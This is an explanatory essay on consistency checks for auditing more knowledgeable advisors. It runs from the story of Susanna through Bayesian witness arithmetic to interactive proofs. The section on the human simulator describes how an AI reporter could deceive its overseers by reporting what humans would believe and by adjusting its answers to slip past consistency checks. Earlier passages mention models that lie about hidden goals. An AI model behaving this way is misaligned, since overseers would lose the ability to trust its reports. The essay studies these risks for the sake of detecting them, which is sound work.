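# Consistency checks on advisors who know more than their auditors

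## What consistency checks are and who needs them

A consistency check tests whether several claims satisfy a relation that the true answers must satisfy. The checker does not have to know the true answers, so the method works even on someone who knows far more about the subject. Police interviewers, fraud investigators and AI researchers use such checks.

An old example is the story of Susanna, from the Catholic Book of Daniel. Two elders who serve as judges in Babylon hide in Susanna's garden and tell her to sleep with them. When she refuses, they accuse her of adultery, saying they saw her lying with a young man who got away. In *Daniel, Chapter 13*, published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the assembly believes the two men "since they were elders and judges of the people" and condemns her to death. A boy named Daniel objects, tells the crowd to separate the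 elders, and asks each one which tree he saw the couple under. One names a mastic tree and the other an oak, so the assembly executes them instead.

Daniel had not been in the garden, and there was no right answer for him to know, since the meeting never took place. He only needed to know that two people who watched the same event under the same tree must name the same tree. The elders shared a story about the maids, the gates and the escape, but evidently not about the tree, which nobody had yet asked about. According to the bishops' notes, a mastic is small and an oak majestic, so an innocent mix-up is hard to believe. Oddly, before the second elder has come in, Daniel tells the first that he will lose his head for lying. Daniel has divine help in the story, but an auditor without it has no evidence of a lie until both answers are in.

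### The auditor's problem

The assembly was in the position of anyone who depends on an expert. The advisor is the person or AI system whose claims need checking, and the auditor is whoever has to check them but can't judge them directly. The ground truth is the correct answer, which the auditor doesn't have.

Philosophers have studied this predicament. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should evaluate expert testimony and decide which of several rival experts is most credible. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a layperson can try to assess either the issue itself or the reliability of the experts. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts, because the experts' training gives them an advantage on the issue that the layperson, by hypothesis, lacks.

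Auditors therefore often cannot redo the expert's work. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses chess as a clear example. The best chess programs play better than any human, so a human can see that a program won but cannot say whether a particular move was right.

An auditor can check some advice by waiting for the outcome, but usually has to act on the advice before then. Sometimes the outcome can never be observed. If a judge jails a suspect because an advisor predicted a new crime, nobody will find out whether the suspect would have committed it.

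Susanna nearly died because people trusted her accusers' credentials. Credentials are evidence that an advisor is in a position to know the answer, but much weaker evidence that the advisor is reporting it. Watching the speaker doesn't help much either. People who judge by behaviour tell lies from truths with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance, according to a large meta-analysis cited in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*.

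A consistency check falls somewhere between assessing the issue and assessing the expert. The auditor looks only at how the expert's claims fit together, which can be easy to judge even when each claim is hard to judge on its own.

The problem has become practical because AI models now give advice that few of their users can assess. In a June survey, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 25% of US adults use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms and 20% use them to help understand lab results (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). About 42% of people who had used AI for physical health advice told health researchers at KFF that they did not follow up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*.

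### Lies, honest errors and misleading truths

A lie is a statement that an advisor presents as true but believes is false, whether or not it is actually false. An honest error is a false statement that the advisor believes. This use of belief to define a lie also appears in *Telling FIBS*, where Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) needed a definition strict enough to label training data for lie detectors that work on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They used the "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes is false, to avoid the philosophical uncertainty around deception, which usually involves the speaker's intent.

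Whether a speaker is lying depends on what they believe, and the statement itself may be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and they arrest him. Ibbieta lied, although what he told them was true. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise accept that a knowing falsehood can be objectively true.

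Mary, in another of the encyclopedia's examples, does the reverse. John asks whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Her answer is a misleading truth, or palter, which is a statement the speaker believes but makes in order to create a false belief. Some philosophers count it as a lie because the speaker intends to deceive. The traditional definition does not, since it requires the speaker to disbelieve the statement, and Hollinsworth and colleagues also exclude misleading truths. The exclusion matters to an auditor because comparing Mary's answer with Valentino's medical file would reveal no inconsistency.

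It is hard to establish what a model believes, even though researchers can rerun it at will. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is that the conversation already contains the fact, as when a software tool returns one result and the model reports another. The second is that the model's answer changes when researchers remove the pressure it was under. The third is that the model could not have done well in training without acquiring the belief.

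In one case, two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them has it. That model is lying and the other is honest, and nobody could tell which is which by reading the denials. Consistency checks have the same limitation because they work on what advisors say. They can expose a false statement, but showing that the advisor knew it was false takes further evidence.

### The form of a check

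Fluri and colleagues put the idea in general terms. Take some questions x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and their unknown true answers y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. A consistency rule has the form

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ)

If the questions stand in relation P, then the true answers must stand in relation Q. The auditor picks questions for which P holds, puts them to the advisor, and checks whether the advisor's answers stand in relation Q. If they don't, that is a violation, and at least one of the answers must be wrong. The auditor has to understand P and Q but doesn't need to know any of the true answers.

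Their example is a football forecast. If an advisor gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, the advisor must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, the opening round. Here P is the fact that no team can win the tournament without surviving the group stage, and Q is the requirement that the second probability be no smaller than the first.

If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, with winning the cup first and surviving the group stage second, the possible outcomes are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The pair (1, 0) cannot occur because a team must survive the group stage to win the cup. The second number is therefore always at least as large as the first. Each probability is a weighted average of the corresponding numbers, so the probability of surviving the group stage must be at least as large as the probability of winning the cup.

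Argentina reached the final and lost 1-0 to Spain in extra time, as PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026) reported. The true pair was therefore (0, 1). That result is weak evidence about whether 50% was a good forecast, since teams with an even chance lose half the time. But an advisor who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage would certainly have made a mistake, and an auditor with no opinion about Argentina's players could have found it years before the first match.

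Daniel's question has the same form. The two questions are "Under what tree did you see them?", put to one elder and then to the other. P is that both questions are about the same event, and Q is that both answers name the same tree. Many useful rules are equalities like this one. For instance, two wordings of the same question should get the same answer. Other rules, like the football rule, require the answers to be in a certain order. Fluri and colleagues used equalities to test chess programs, and both equalities and orderings to test language models' forecasts. They found violations in all of these systems.

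The auditor does need to know enough to be sure that P implies Q. Someone who had never heard of a group stage could not have written the football check. An auditor can also get the rule wrong. Fluri and colleagues used software to reword some of their questions and checked the results by hand, but they acknowledge that a few pairs might plausibly describe different events. An advisor who gave different answers to such a pair would not be making a mistake. They mostly used rules that hold without exception, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that they could trust the ones they found.

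### What an auditor can compare

*Millennia of legal content criteria of lies and truths* observes that researchers in different fields keep rediscovering one aspect of consistency or another. They lack a common taxonomy. A simple one classifies consistency checks by what the auditor compares.

With a single advisor, the auditor can compare that advisor's claims with each other. If only one elder had accused Susanna, Daniel could still have asked him about the tree, the light and the young man's clothes, then asked again a day later. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, a review of the psychological research, distinguishes contradictions within one statement from contradictions between statements that one person makes at different times. The auditor can check a single advisor for both, because both involve statements from only one source.

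When there are several advisors, the auditor can compare their claims, as Daniel did. The review calls this within-group consistency, which applies when interviewers see the members of a group separately. Separation matters because advisors who can hear each other, or who agreed on an answer beforehand, will give matching answers whether or not they are telling the truth.

The auditor can also compare claims with independent records, meaning evidence that the advisor neither produced nor controls. The garden was one such record, since anyone could have gone to see whether a mastic tree grew in it. The household was another, since Daniel might have asked the people who heard the shouting and rushed in by the side gate whether they had seen a young man running away. A diary kept by one of the elders would not have qualified, however official it looked, because it would have been another claim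 by the same advisor.

Psychologists who assess suspects' statements use much the same division. *A true denial or a false confession?* compares 257 true statements with 77 false ones on criteria that include internal coherence, coherence with other statements and coherence with other evidence. The true statements scored higher on internal coherence, but by about a third of a standard deviation at most, and the two groups hardly differed on coherence with other evidence. So a careful reading does not usually expose a lie. The elders' lie, too, was exposed only when somebody asked about the tree.

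### Detection rate, false positive rate and base rate

Since no check is perfect, an auditor needs to know how often it goes wrong and in which direction. The detection rate is the share of lies that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of lies among all the cases checked, and it describes the advisors rather than the check.

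Hollinsworth and colleagues report real figures for a lie detector, although it is not a consistency check, because it reads a model's internal activity instead of comparing the model's answers. On the two models that denied having a hidden goal, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Suppose an auditor applied a test with those rates to 1,000 statements, 100 of which were lies.

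| | Lies | Honest statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 94 | 27 | 121 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 94 out of 100, the false positive rate is 27 out of 900, and the base rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because anyone can catch every liar by flagging everybody. An auditor who counts contradictions, instead of giving a verdict of consistent or inconsistent, has to decide how many are enough for a flag. A lower threshold will catch more liars but also accuse more honest people. The base rate matters too. In the table, 27 of the 121 flagged statements are honest, and that proportion would rise if lies were rarer.

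## What contradiction and agreement prove

### What a violation proves

A violation proves that at least one of the advisor's answers is false, but not which one. In the football example, the 50% chance of winning the cup may be too high, the 40% chance of surviving the group stage may be too low, or both may be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of three claims about height. One is that Jane is taller than Martha, another is that Martha is taller than Karen, and the last is that Karen is taller than Jane. Any two of these can be true together, so an auditor who compares claims two at a time will find nothing wrong. The three cannot all be true, but reversing any one of them removes the contradiction. The auditor therefore knows that at least one claim is false but has no more reason to suspect one than another.

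An auditor can also use disagreements to find a minimum number of errors. Suppose two advisors answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40. One must be wrong each time they disagree, so together they made at least 40 mistakes, and at least one advisor made 20 or more. An auditor who required 90% accuracy from both would know that at least one had fallen short, without knowing the right answer to any question.

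*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this principle to build "no-knowledge alarms" for AI models that grade other models' work. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let all the graders reach it. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which cannot determine what is causing the smoke. The no-knowledge alarm also does not go off when the graders agree. In the example, the advisors could be wrong on all 60 questions where they gave the same answer, and logic alone could not reveal this.

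The alarm assumes that each question has a right answer. Human experts who compared pairs of chatbot responses for the MT-Bench benchmark agreed with each other about 80% of the time. The experts may have often made mistakes, or some pairs may have had no better response. As Corrada-Emmanuel says, telling which requires knowledge of the subject.

Showing that an advisor lied takes even more evidence, because honest advisors also forget things, misread questions and change their minds. The chess programs that Fluri and colleagues tested sometimes rated a position differently, with no intent to deceive, after a rotation of the board that made no difference to the game. Daniel's case against the elders needed the extra premise that honest witnesses would hardly ever confuse a mastic with an oak.

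### What passing proves

How much a result tells the auditor depends on how often honest and lying advisors produce it. For a pass, Bayes' rule gives

odds of honesty after a pass = odds of honesty before × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | lying)

Suppose honest advisors pass a check 95% of the time, liars pass it 50% of the time, and one advisor in ten is lying. Out of 1,000 advisors, 855 honest ones and 50 liars will pass, so a pass raises the probability that an advisor is honest from 90% to 94%. A failure is stronger evidence. The other 45 honest advisors and 50 liars will fail, so a failure raises the probability that an advisor is lying from 10% to 53%.

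An auditor might hope to make up for a weak check by repeating it. If liars have an independent 50% chance of passing each of ten checks, only about one in 1,000 will pass them all. About 60% of honest advisors will pass all ten, assuming their slips are independent, so a clean record multiplies the odds that an advisor is honest by about 600.

But liars might also pass 50% of the time because half of them have prepared a consistent story and always pass, while the rest have prepared nothing and always fail. The pass rate on a single check would be the same. After ten checks, though, half of the liars would still have a clean record, so a clean record would multiply the odds of honesty by only 1.2. That is less than the 1.9 from passing one check, because some honest advisors would have failed at least one of the ten.

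Passing a consistency check can be evidence against an advisor. Liars who rehearse may pass more often than honest advisors who don't, just as fraudulent papers can be tidier than honest ones. The ratio of the honest advisors' pass rate to the liars' pass rate is then below 1.

An auditor who has found no violation cannot conclude that there are none. One counterexample proves that an advisor is inconsistent, but Fluri and colleagues point out that it is hard to prove an advisor consistent. For example, it is NP-hard to verify that no small change to an input will change a model's output. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem is fast in every case.

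### Two witnesses and 100 suspects

When advisors agree, the auditor needs to know how they came to agree. Suppose two witnesses each name one of 100 suspects. Each is right with probability one half and otherwise names one of the 99 innocent suspects at random.

If the witnesses act independently, both name the culprit with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both are wrong with probability 1/4 as well, but then they pick the same innocent person only one time in 99, which gives 1/4 × 1/99 = 1/396. So if they agree,

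P(right | agree) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/396) = 99/100

One witness alone leaves the auditor at 50%, and a second who independently says the same thing raises that to 99%.

Now suppose the witnesses act together. Either both are honest and name the culprit, or both lie and name an innocent person they agreed on beforehand, and the two cases are equally likely. Each witness is still right half the time, so their individual records look the same as before. But they always agree, whether or not they are lying, so their agreement leaves the probability that they named the culprit at 50%.

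In practice an auditor rarely knows whether the witnesses have talked. The same arithmetic covers the cases in between.

| Chance that the witnesses act together | Chance that the name they agree on is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |

Agreement among more witnesses can make their answer less likely to be correct. Suppose each witness is right half the time, and there is a 10% chance that they are all acting together. If two witnesses give the same name, the probability that it is correct is 84%. A third who agrees lowers it to 76%, and ten who agree lower it to 50%. Ten independent witnesses would all name the culprit only about once in 1,000 cases, so a conspiracy is a much more likely explanation for their agreement. Auditors sometimes increase this risk by rewarding advisors for agreeing, which gives them a reason to coordinate.

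Agreement also proves less when there are few possible answers. With only two suspects, a witness who is wrong can give only one name, and two independent witnesses who agree are right only 50% of the time. Daniel did well to ask which tree it was, because two liars could easily have given the same answer by chance if he had asked whether it was a mastic.

### The philosophers' witnesses

Philosophers have argued about agreeing witnesses for 80 years, because witnesses are the standard example in the debate over coherentism, the view that beliefs can justify each other by fitting together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis imagined rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Unless they are telling the truth, he wrote, "this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because each false witness could have told so many other stories. Lewis thought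 that each report needed at least a little credibility of its own. In 1985, Laurence BonJour argued that it needed none, as long as the witnesses were independent.

Michael Huemer in 1997, and Erik Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that BonJour's claim fails on the usual definitions. Let A be the claim that a certain suspect is guilty, and let E₁ and E₂ be two independent reports that say so. Then

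P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(not A | E₁, E₂) = P(A) / P(not A) × P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)

If a report has no credibility, the witness is just as likely to make it when A is false as when A is true. Its fraction is then 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. If two witnesses draw names from a hat and both draw the same one, that suspect's chance of guilt stays at 1 in 100. But agreement among many witnesses can be strong evidence even if each has only a little credibility. If witnesses are right just 2% of the time, twice as often as by guessing, two who agree are right only about 4% of the time, but ten who agree are right 92% of the time.

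*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (Roche 2010) defends BonJour by reading him differently. According to the encyclopedia, Roche takes BonJour to mean only that a single report leaves its claim at 50%, not that it leaves the probability unchanged. The witnesses with 100 suspects meet that condition, and their independent agreement raises the auditor's probability from 50% to 99%. But the suspect's chance of guilt was 1% before anybody spoke, so a single report that raises it to 50% is already substantial evidence. On this reading BonJour's claim holds, but it is much closer to Lewis's.

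Later results concern degrees of coherence. Philosophers have proposed several ways to score how well two claims A and B fit together, including

C₁ = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

C₂ = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

When two witnesses name the same person, C₁ is always 1, however many suspects there are. C₂ is 100 when there are 100 suspects and 2 when there are two, so it comes closer to measuring how striking the agreement is. Both scores depend only on what the witnesses say, so they are the same for independent witnesses and for conspirators.

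No such score can guarantee that the more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in 2003 with two sets of three reports. One set is more likely to be true if the sources are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. A score based only on the content of the reports ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it must sometimes be wrong. Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 by varying the probability that two witnesses who make the same claim are reliable.

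These are known as the impossibility results, and several philosophers have tried to limit their consequences for coherentism. Huemer now rejects his own earlier refutation of coherentism. He proposes that a report has no credibility of its own if it provides no support when the other witness fails to back it up. He shows that under this weaker condition, with a different definition of independence, agreement can still support a story. In the encyclopedia entry, Olsson (2025) objects that this saves coherentism by abandoning the standard way of applying probability theory. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that the theorems matter less to knowledge than philosophers have supposed. According to Olsson, Poston thinks that BonJour's defeat comes from the probabilistic framework and does not carry over to theories in which claims cohere by explaining one another.

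Staffan Angere's reply is probably the most useful one for an auditor. In his computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability, for almost all the established measures of coherence. Coherence can therefore be a reasonable guide to probability even though it sometimes misleads. Olsson himself allows that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

Much of this debate concerns imperfect sources rather than deliberately deceptive ones. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann compare sources with two extremes, fully reliable truth-tellers and randomizers who flip a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny each claim. Neither extreme describes a source that lies strategically.

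### The consistent false world

An advisor can lie by choosing a false account of the world and answering every question as if it were true. Because the auditor doesn't know the truth, a consistency rule has to hold whatever the truth turns out to be. The rule therefore also holds in the false account, as long as nothing the auditor already knows rules that account out. The advisor will then pass every consistency check. To catch the lie, the auditor has to learn, from a source other than the advisor, a fact that contradicts the account.

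Philosophers raise the same objection to coherentism. For any coherent system of beliefs, there could be another that is just as coherent and contradicts it, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Something similar happens when AI models learn from contradictory data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, measured against all the wrong solutions that could have appeared. When the errors in each type of problem followed a single false rule, the figure was 48.8%, about what a model with no preference would give.

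In the main comparison, the model discounted random falsehoods but not ones that fitted together. However, smaller models showed no preference for the truth even over random errors, and in another experiment a model did favour the truth over a single false rule, by 55.6%.

### The cost of lying

Advisors may find it hard to keep a false account consistent. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks could detect dishonest models, on the assumption that consistency is easier for those who tell the truth. An honest advisor can consult facts that already fit together, but a liar has to make invented claims fit, and the work grows faster than the number of claims. Two claims make one pair to reconcile, 10 make 45, and 20 make 190.

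Three claims can contradict each other even when every pair is consistent, as the heights of Jane, Martha and Karen showed. Twenty claims that can each be true or false allow about a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly, but 100 claims allow more than 10³⁰. If the rules link three or more claims at a time, finding a combination that satisfies them all is NP-hard in general. On this view, an auditor should keep asking questions, because an honest advisor can answer each one with little effort, while a liar needs more and more effort to stay consistent.

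Most liars need to invent only a few facts. A mechanic who charges for new brake pads without fitting them can describe the rest of the morning from memory, including that the car came in at nine and that he put it on the lift. If 19 of his 20 claims are true, the false one appears in only 19 of the 190 pairs of claims that an auditor could compare. The other 171 pairs are consistent without any effort from him. If he also has to lie about what he did with the old pads, 37 pairs include a false claim.

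The mechanic also avoids the hard search for a consistent set of claims, because he starts with the truth, changes one claim, and repairs whatever that breaks. His lie becomes hard to keep consistent only if the fact he changed has many consequences that the auditor can ask about. So if he lied about the brake pads, 20 questions about them will test him more than 200 about his morning.

### The human simulator

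An AI advisor could also base its answers on the false picture of the world that its auditor already believes. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen and what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, answers people's questions about what the predictor knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the right answers.

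Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator puts what the predictor knows into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the vault's actions would believe, and reports that. Both give the same answers in training, because the cases are simple enough that people's beliefs about them are true. But if a thief tampers with the camera so skilfully that no human could tell, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

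An auditor who looks at one case at a time won't catch the human simulator, since its answers are exactly what the auditor would have said. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty for inconsistency across cases. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical cases but is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator.

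In a subtler example, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. In one group of cases, the vault stops him 1% of the time, and a harmless-looking step in the vault's actions leads to tampering with the camera 49% of the time. The predictor knows about the step, but people think it leads to tampering only 1% of the time. The camera shows the diamond in place in about half of these cases. When it does, people would see two equally likely explanations, a successful defence or tampering, and would hardly ever believe that both had happened.

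The human simulator therefore reports a safe diamond in about 25% of cases, tampering in about 25%, and both together in only 0.5%. If the two reports were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a safe diamond in 1%, and the two coincide about as often as they would by chance. An auditor who couldn't judge any single answer could still notice that the human simulator gives both reports together much less often than chance would predict.

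To hide such patterns, a dishonest reporter would have to consider many other cases before it answered. If the auditor chose the cases at random, the number the reporter had to consider would grow exponentially, and answering honestly might take the least computation. This is the argument that lying is harder than telling the truth, applied to a machine that training pushes towards solutions that need little computation.

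Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own proposal. A reporter could start as a human simulator, search for correlations that a human would find suspicious, and adjust its answers to remove them. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. The strategy might also need little computation, since the reporter has to model only what humans can check. It could find where humans are wrong by using a model twice as large as the human's, even if the predictor were a trillion times as large.

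The Alignment Research Center doesn't accept consistency as a solution, but it calls its own argument against it "very far from watertight" and thinks that some consistency check may yet give honest reporters a large advantage. Its follow-up, *ELK prize results*, describes a further difficulty for proposals that try to recognise a human simulator by how well it predicts people, since a disguised simulator could deliberately predict them badly.

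Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's knowledge is, whereas a human simulator searches for explanations that make its answers consistent. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to examine both the answers and how the system computes them. Christiano and colleagues admitted that the idea was still "pretty vague" and that they could not yet say what would count as a reason for consistency.

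## Checks with mathematical guarantees, and tests that can be passed without knowledge

For some mathematical claims, an auditor can check an advisor who has unlimited computing power using only coin flips and some arithmetic. However clever the advisor is, a false claim will fail the check with a probability that the auditor can calculate in advance. But under fairly general conditions, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test that reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

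### Checking a program against itself

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) defines a program checker, which receives a program, an input and the program's answer. The checker can also run the program on other inputs. It must almost always accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost always report a fault if the answer is wrong. It should also take less time than the program, so it cannot solve the problem again.

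According to a grant summary on Grantome, program checking is a compromise. Proving that a program always works is hard, and testing it on some examples gives no mathematical guarantee. A checker gives a guarantee, but only about the specific answer it checks.

Suppose a program has to decide whether two diagrams show the same network with the points in different places. If it answers yes, the auditor can ask which point matches which and check every line. If it answers no, there is no matching to check. Instead, the auditor secretly chooses one of the diagrams by coin toss, shuffles its points, and asks whether the result shows the same network as the first diagram. A correct program will answer yes if the auditor shuffled the first diagram and no if the auditor shuffled the second.

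But if both diagrams show the same network after all, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which one it came from. However powerful the program is, it can give the expected answer only half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds with a false answer is less than one in a million.

### Multiplying by a random list

Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found an even simpler check for matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an advisor multiplies two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports that the product is C. Redoing the work by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the auditor tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones, and checks whether

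A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a table by a list takes at most a million multiplications, and the auditor does it only three times.

In a smaller example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the advisor reports 51 instead of 50. The coin could produce four lists.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
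| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The false product passes half the time here, and no false product of any size can do better. *Lecture 13*, a set of University of Washington course notes on randomised algorithms, has a short proof. Let D = AB − C be the table of errors. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say dᵢⱼ in row i and column j. The false product passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in row i, which is

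dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ

Suppose the auditor has tossed the coin for every position except j. Changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the sum by dᵢⱼ, so the sum can be zero for at most one of the two values. The last toss therefore exposes the error with probability at least one half. A correct product always passes, so one failure proves that C is wrong. With new tosses each round, a wrong product passes 20 rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

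The auditor must toss the coins after the advisor has reported C, because an advisor who knew that r would be (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C and still pass.

### What a linearity test leaves open

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test for advisors who answer questions about a function too large to write down. A lamp with 100 switches can serve as an example. Some switches have no effect, and flipping any of the others changes whether the lamp is on. The lamp is off when every switch is off. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to set the switches, and for any setting x the advisor will say whether the lamp is on, f(x) = 1, or off, f(x) = 0.

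The auditor picks two settings x and y at random and checks whether

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y)

The sums use the two-element field, which contains only 0 and 1 and where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose only the first and third of three switches work. The settings 110 and 011 each have one working switch on, so both light the lamp. Their sum is 101, which has both working switches on, so the lamp is off. The equation holds here because 1 + 1 = 0. It holds for every pair of settings, however the lamp is wired, because the lamp's behaviour is a linear function of the switches.

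If the advisor's answers differ from every linear function on at least a fraction ε of the settings, one round detects this with probability at least ε. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues proved this for ε up to one half in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, and Kaufman, Litsyn and Xie later improved the bound in *Breaking the ε-Soundness Bound of the Linearity Test over GF(2)*. Answers that differ from every linear function on at least 10% of the settings have at most about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 rounds.

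An advisor whose answers are wrong for only a few settings would probably pass, but the auditor can correct those errors with a method called majority correction, which is used in a proof from MIT OpenCourseWare. To find the value for a setting x, the auditor picks a random y, adds the advisor's answers for y and x + y, and repeats this with other random choices of y. The sum that occurs most often is the corrected value. If the advisor's answers differ from a linear function on 1% of settings, each sum equals that function's value at x at least 98% of the time, even if the advisor's direct answer for x is wrong.

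None of this establishes that the advisor has described the real lamp. The test checks only whether the answers fit a linear function, and a consistent false account can do that. An advisor who says that the lamp never comes on answers 0 every time, and 0 + 0 = 0, so the lie passes every round. So does any other linear account that is wrong about which switches work.

The auditor can expose such a world by trying the real lamp a few times. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all settings, because flipping a switch that matters to only one of them turns agreement into disagreement. A false wiring plan therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching the lamp on 20 randomly chosen settings. Working out the wiring without an advisor would take 100 tries.

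The linearity test also assumes that the answers come from a fixed function, as they do from a program that starts afresh each time. An advisor who remembers the first two questions can pass by inventing both answers and giving their sum as the third. Program checkers generally rely on the same assumption, although the network example doesn't.

### The sum-check protocol

In an interactive proof, the advisor has unlimited computing power and can base each reply on everything said so far. Computer scientists call the advisor the prover and the auditor the verifier. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) gives the two requirements. If the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the auditor must end up convinced. If the claim is false, the auditor must have only a small chance of being convinced, whatever the advisor does.

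The sum-check protocol is the central example. Suppose both sides know the formula

g(x, y) = 3x + 2y + 5xy

and the advisor makes a claim about its total over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 3 + 2 + 10 = 15, but the advisor claims 16.

The auditor first asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The honest reply is 11x + 2, which is 2 when x = 0 and 13 when x = 1. These values add up to 15, so an advisor who has claimed 16 must send a false formula, such as 12x + 2. The auditor checks that 2 + 14 = 16, then picks a random whole number from 1 to 100 for x, say 7. The advisor's formula gives 86, while the true one gives 79.

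The advisor must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 86. The auditor asks for g(7, y) as a formula in y. The honest reply, 37y + 21, would give a total of 79, so the advisor sends 44y + 21, which gives 86. The auditor picks a random y, say 4, and the advisor's formula gives 197. The auditor can now work out g(7, 4) directly. It is 169, so the advisor's claim was false.

A lying advisor can avoid detection only by luck. Each reply must be the formula for a straight line, because g contains neither x² nor y². Two different lines cross at most once, so a false line agrees with the true one for at most one of the 100 numbers the auditor might pick. With two rounds, the auditor misses the lie at most 2% of the time.

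An auditor could add four numbers without help, but a similar formula with 30 variables has about a billion values to add. Checking a claimed total would take only 30 rounds and one calculation at the end. If the auditor picked random numbers from 1 to a million, a false total would pass at most 30 times in a million.

Lying is much harder for this advisor than for the mechanic who lied about brake pads, who could invent a consistent account and stop. An advisor who states a false total must then send a false formula, which almost always leads to another false claim, until the advisor has to state a number that the auditor can calculate alone. The auditor calculates that number from the original formula, so exposing the lie requires no other source.

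### What IP = PSPACE means

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the algebraic methods behind such proofs, and Adi Shamir extended them in his 1992 paper *IP = PSPACE* to show that two classes of problems are the same. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose answers an auditor can verify by an interactive proof in a reasonable amount of time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Reasonable" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

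For an auditor, this means that checking can be far easier than solving. One example is a game like chess, played on boards of any size but with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. Deciding whether White can force a win may take longer than the age of the universe, but the problem is in PSPACE. So an advisor who had solved the game could convince an auditor who plays badly, and an advisor who lied about the solution would almost certainly fail.

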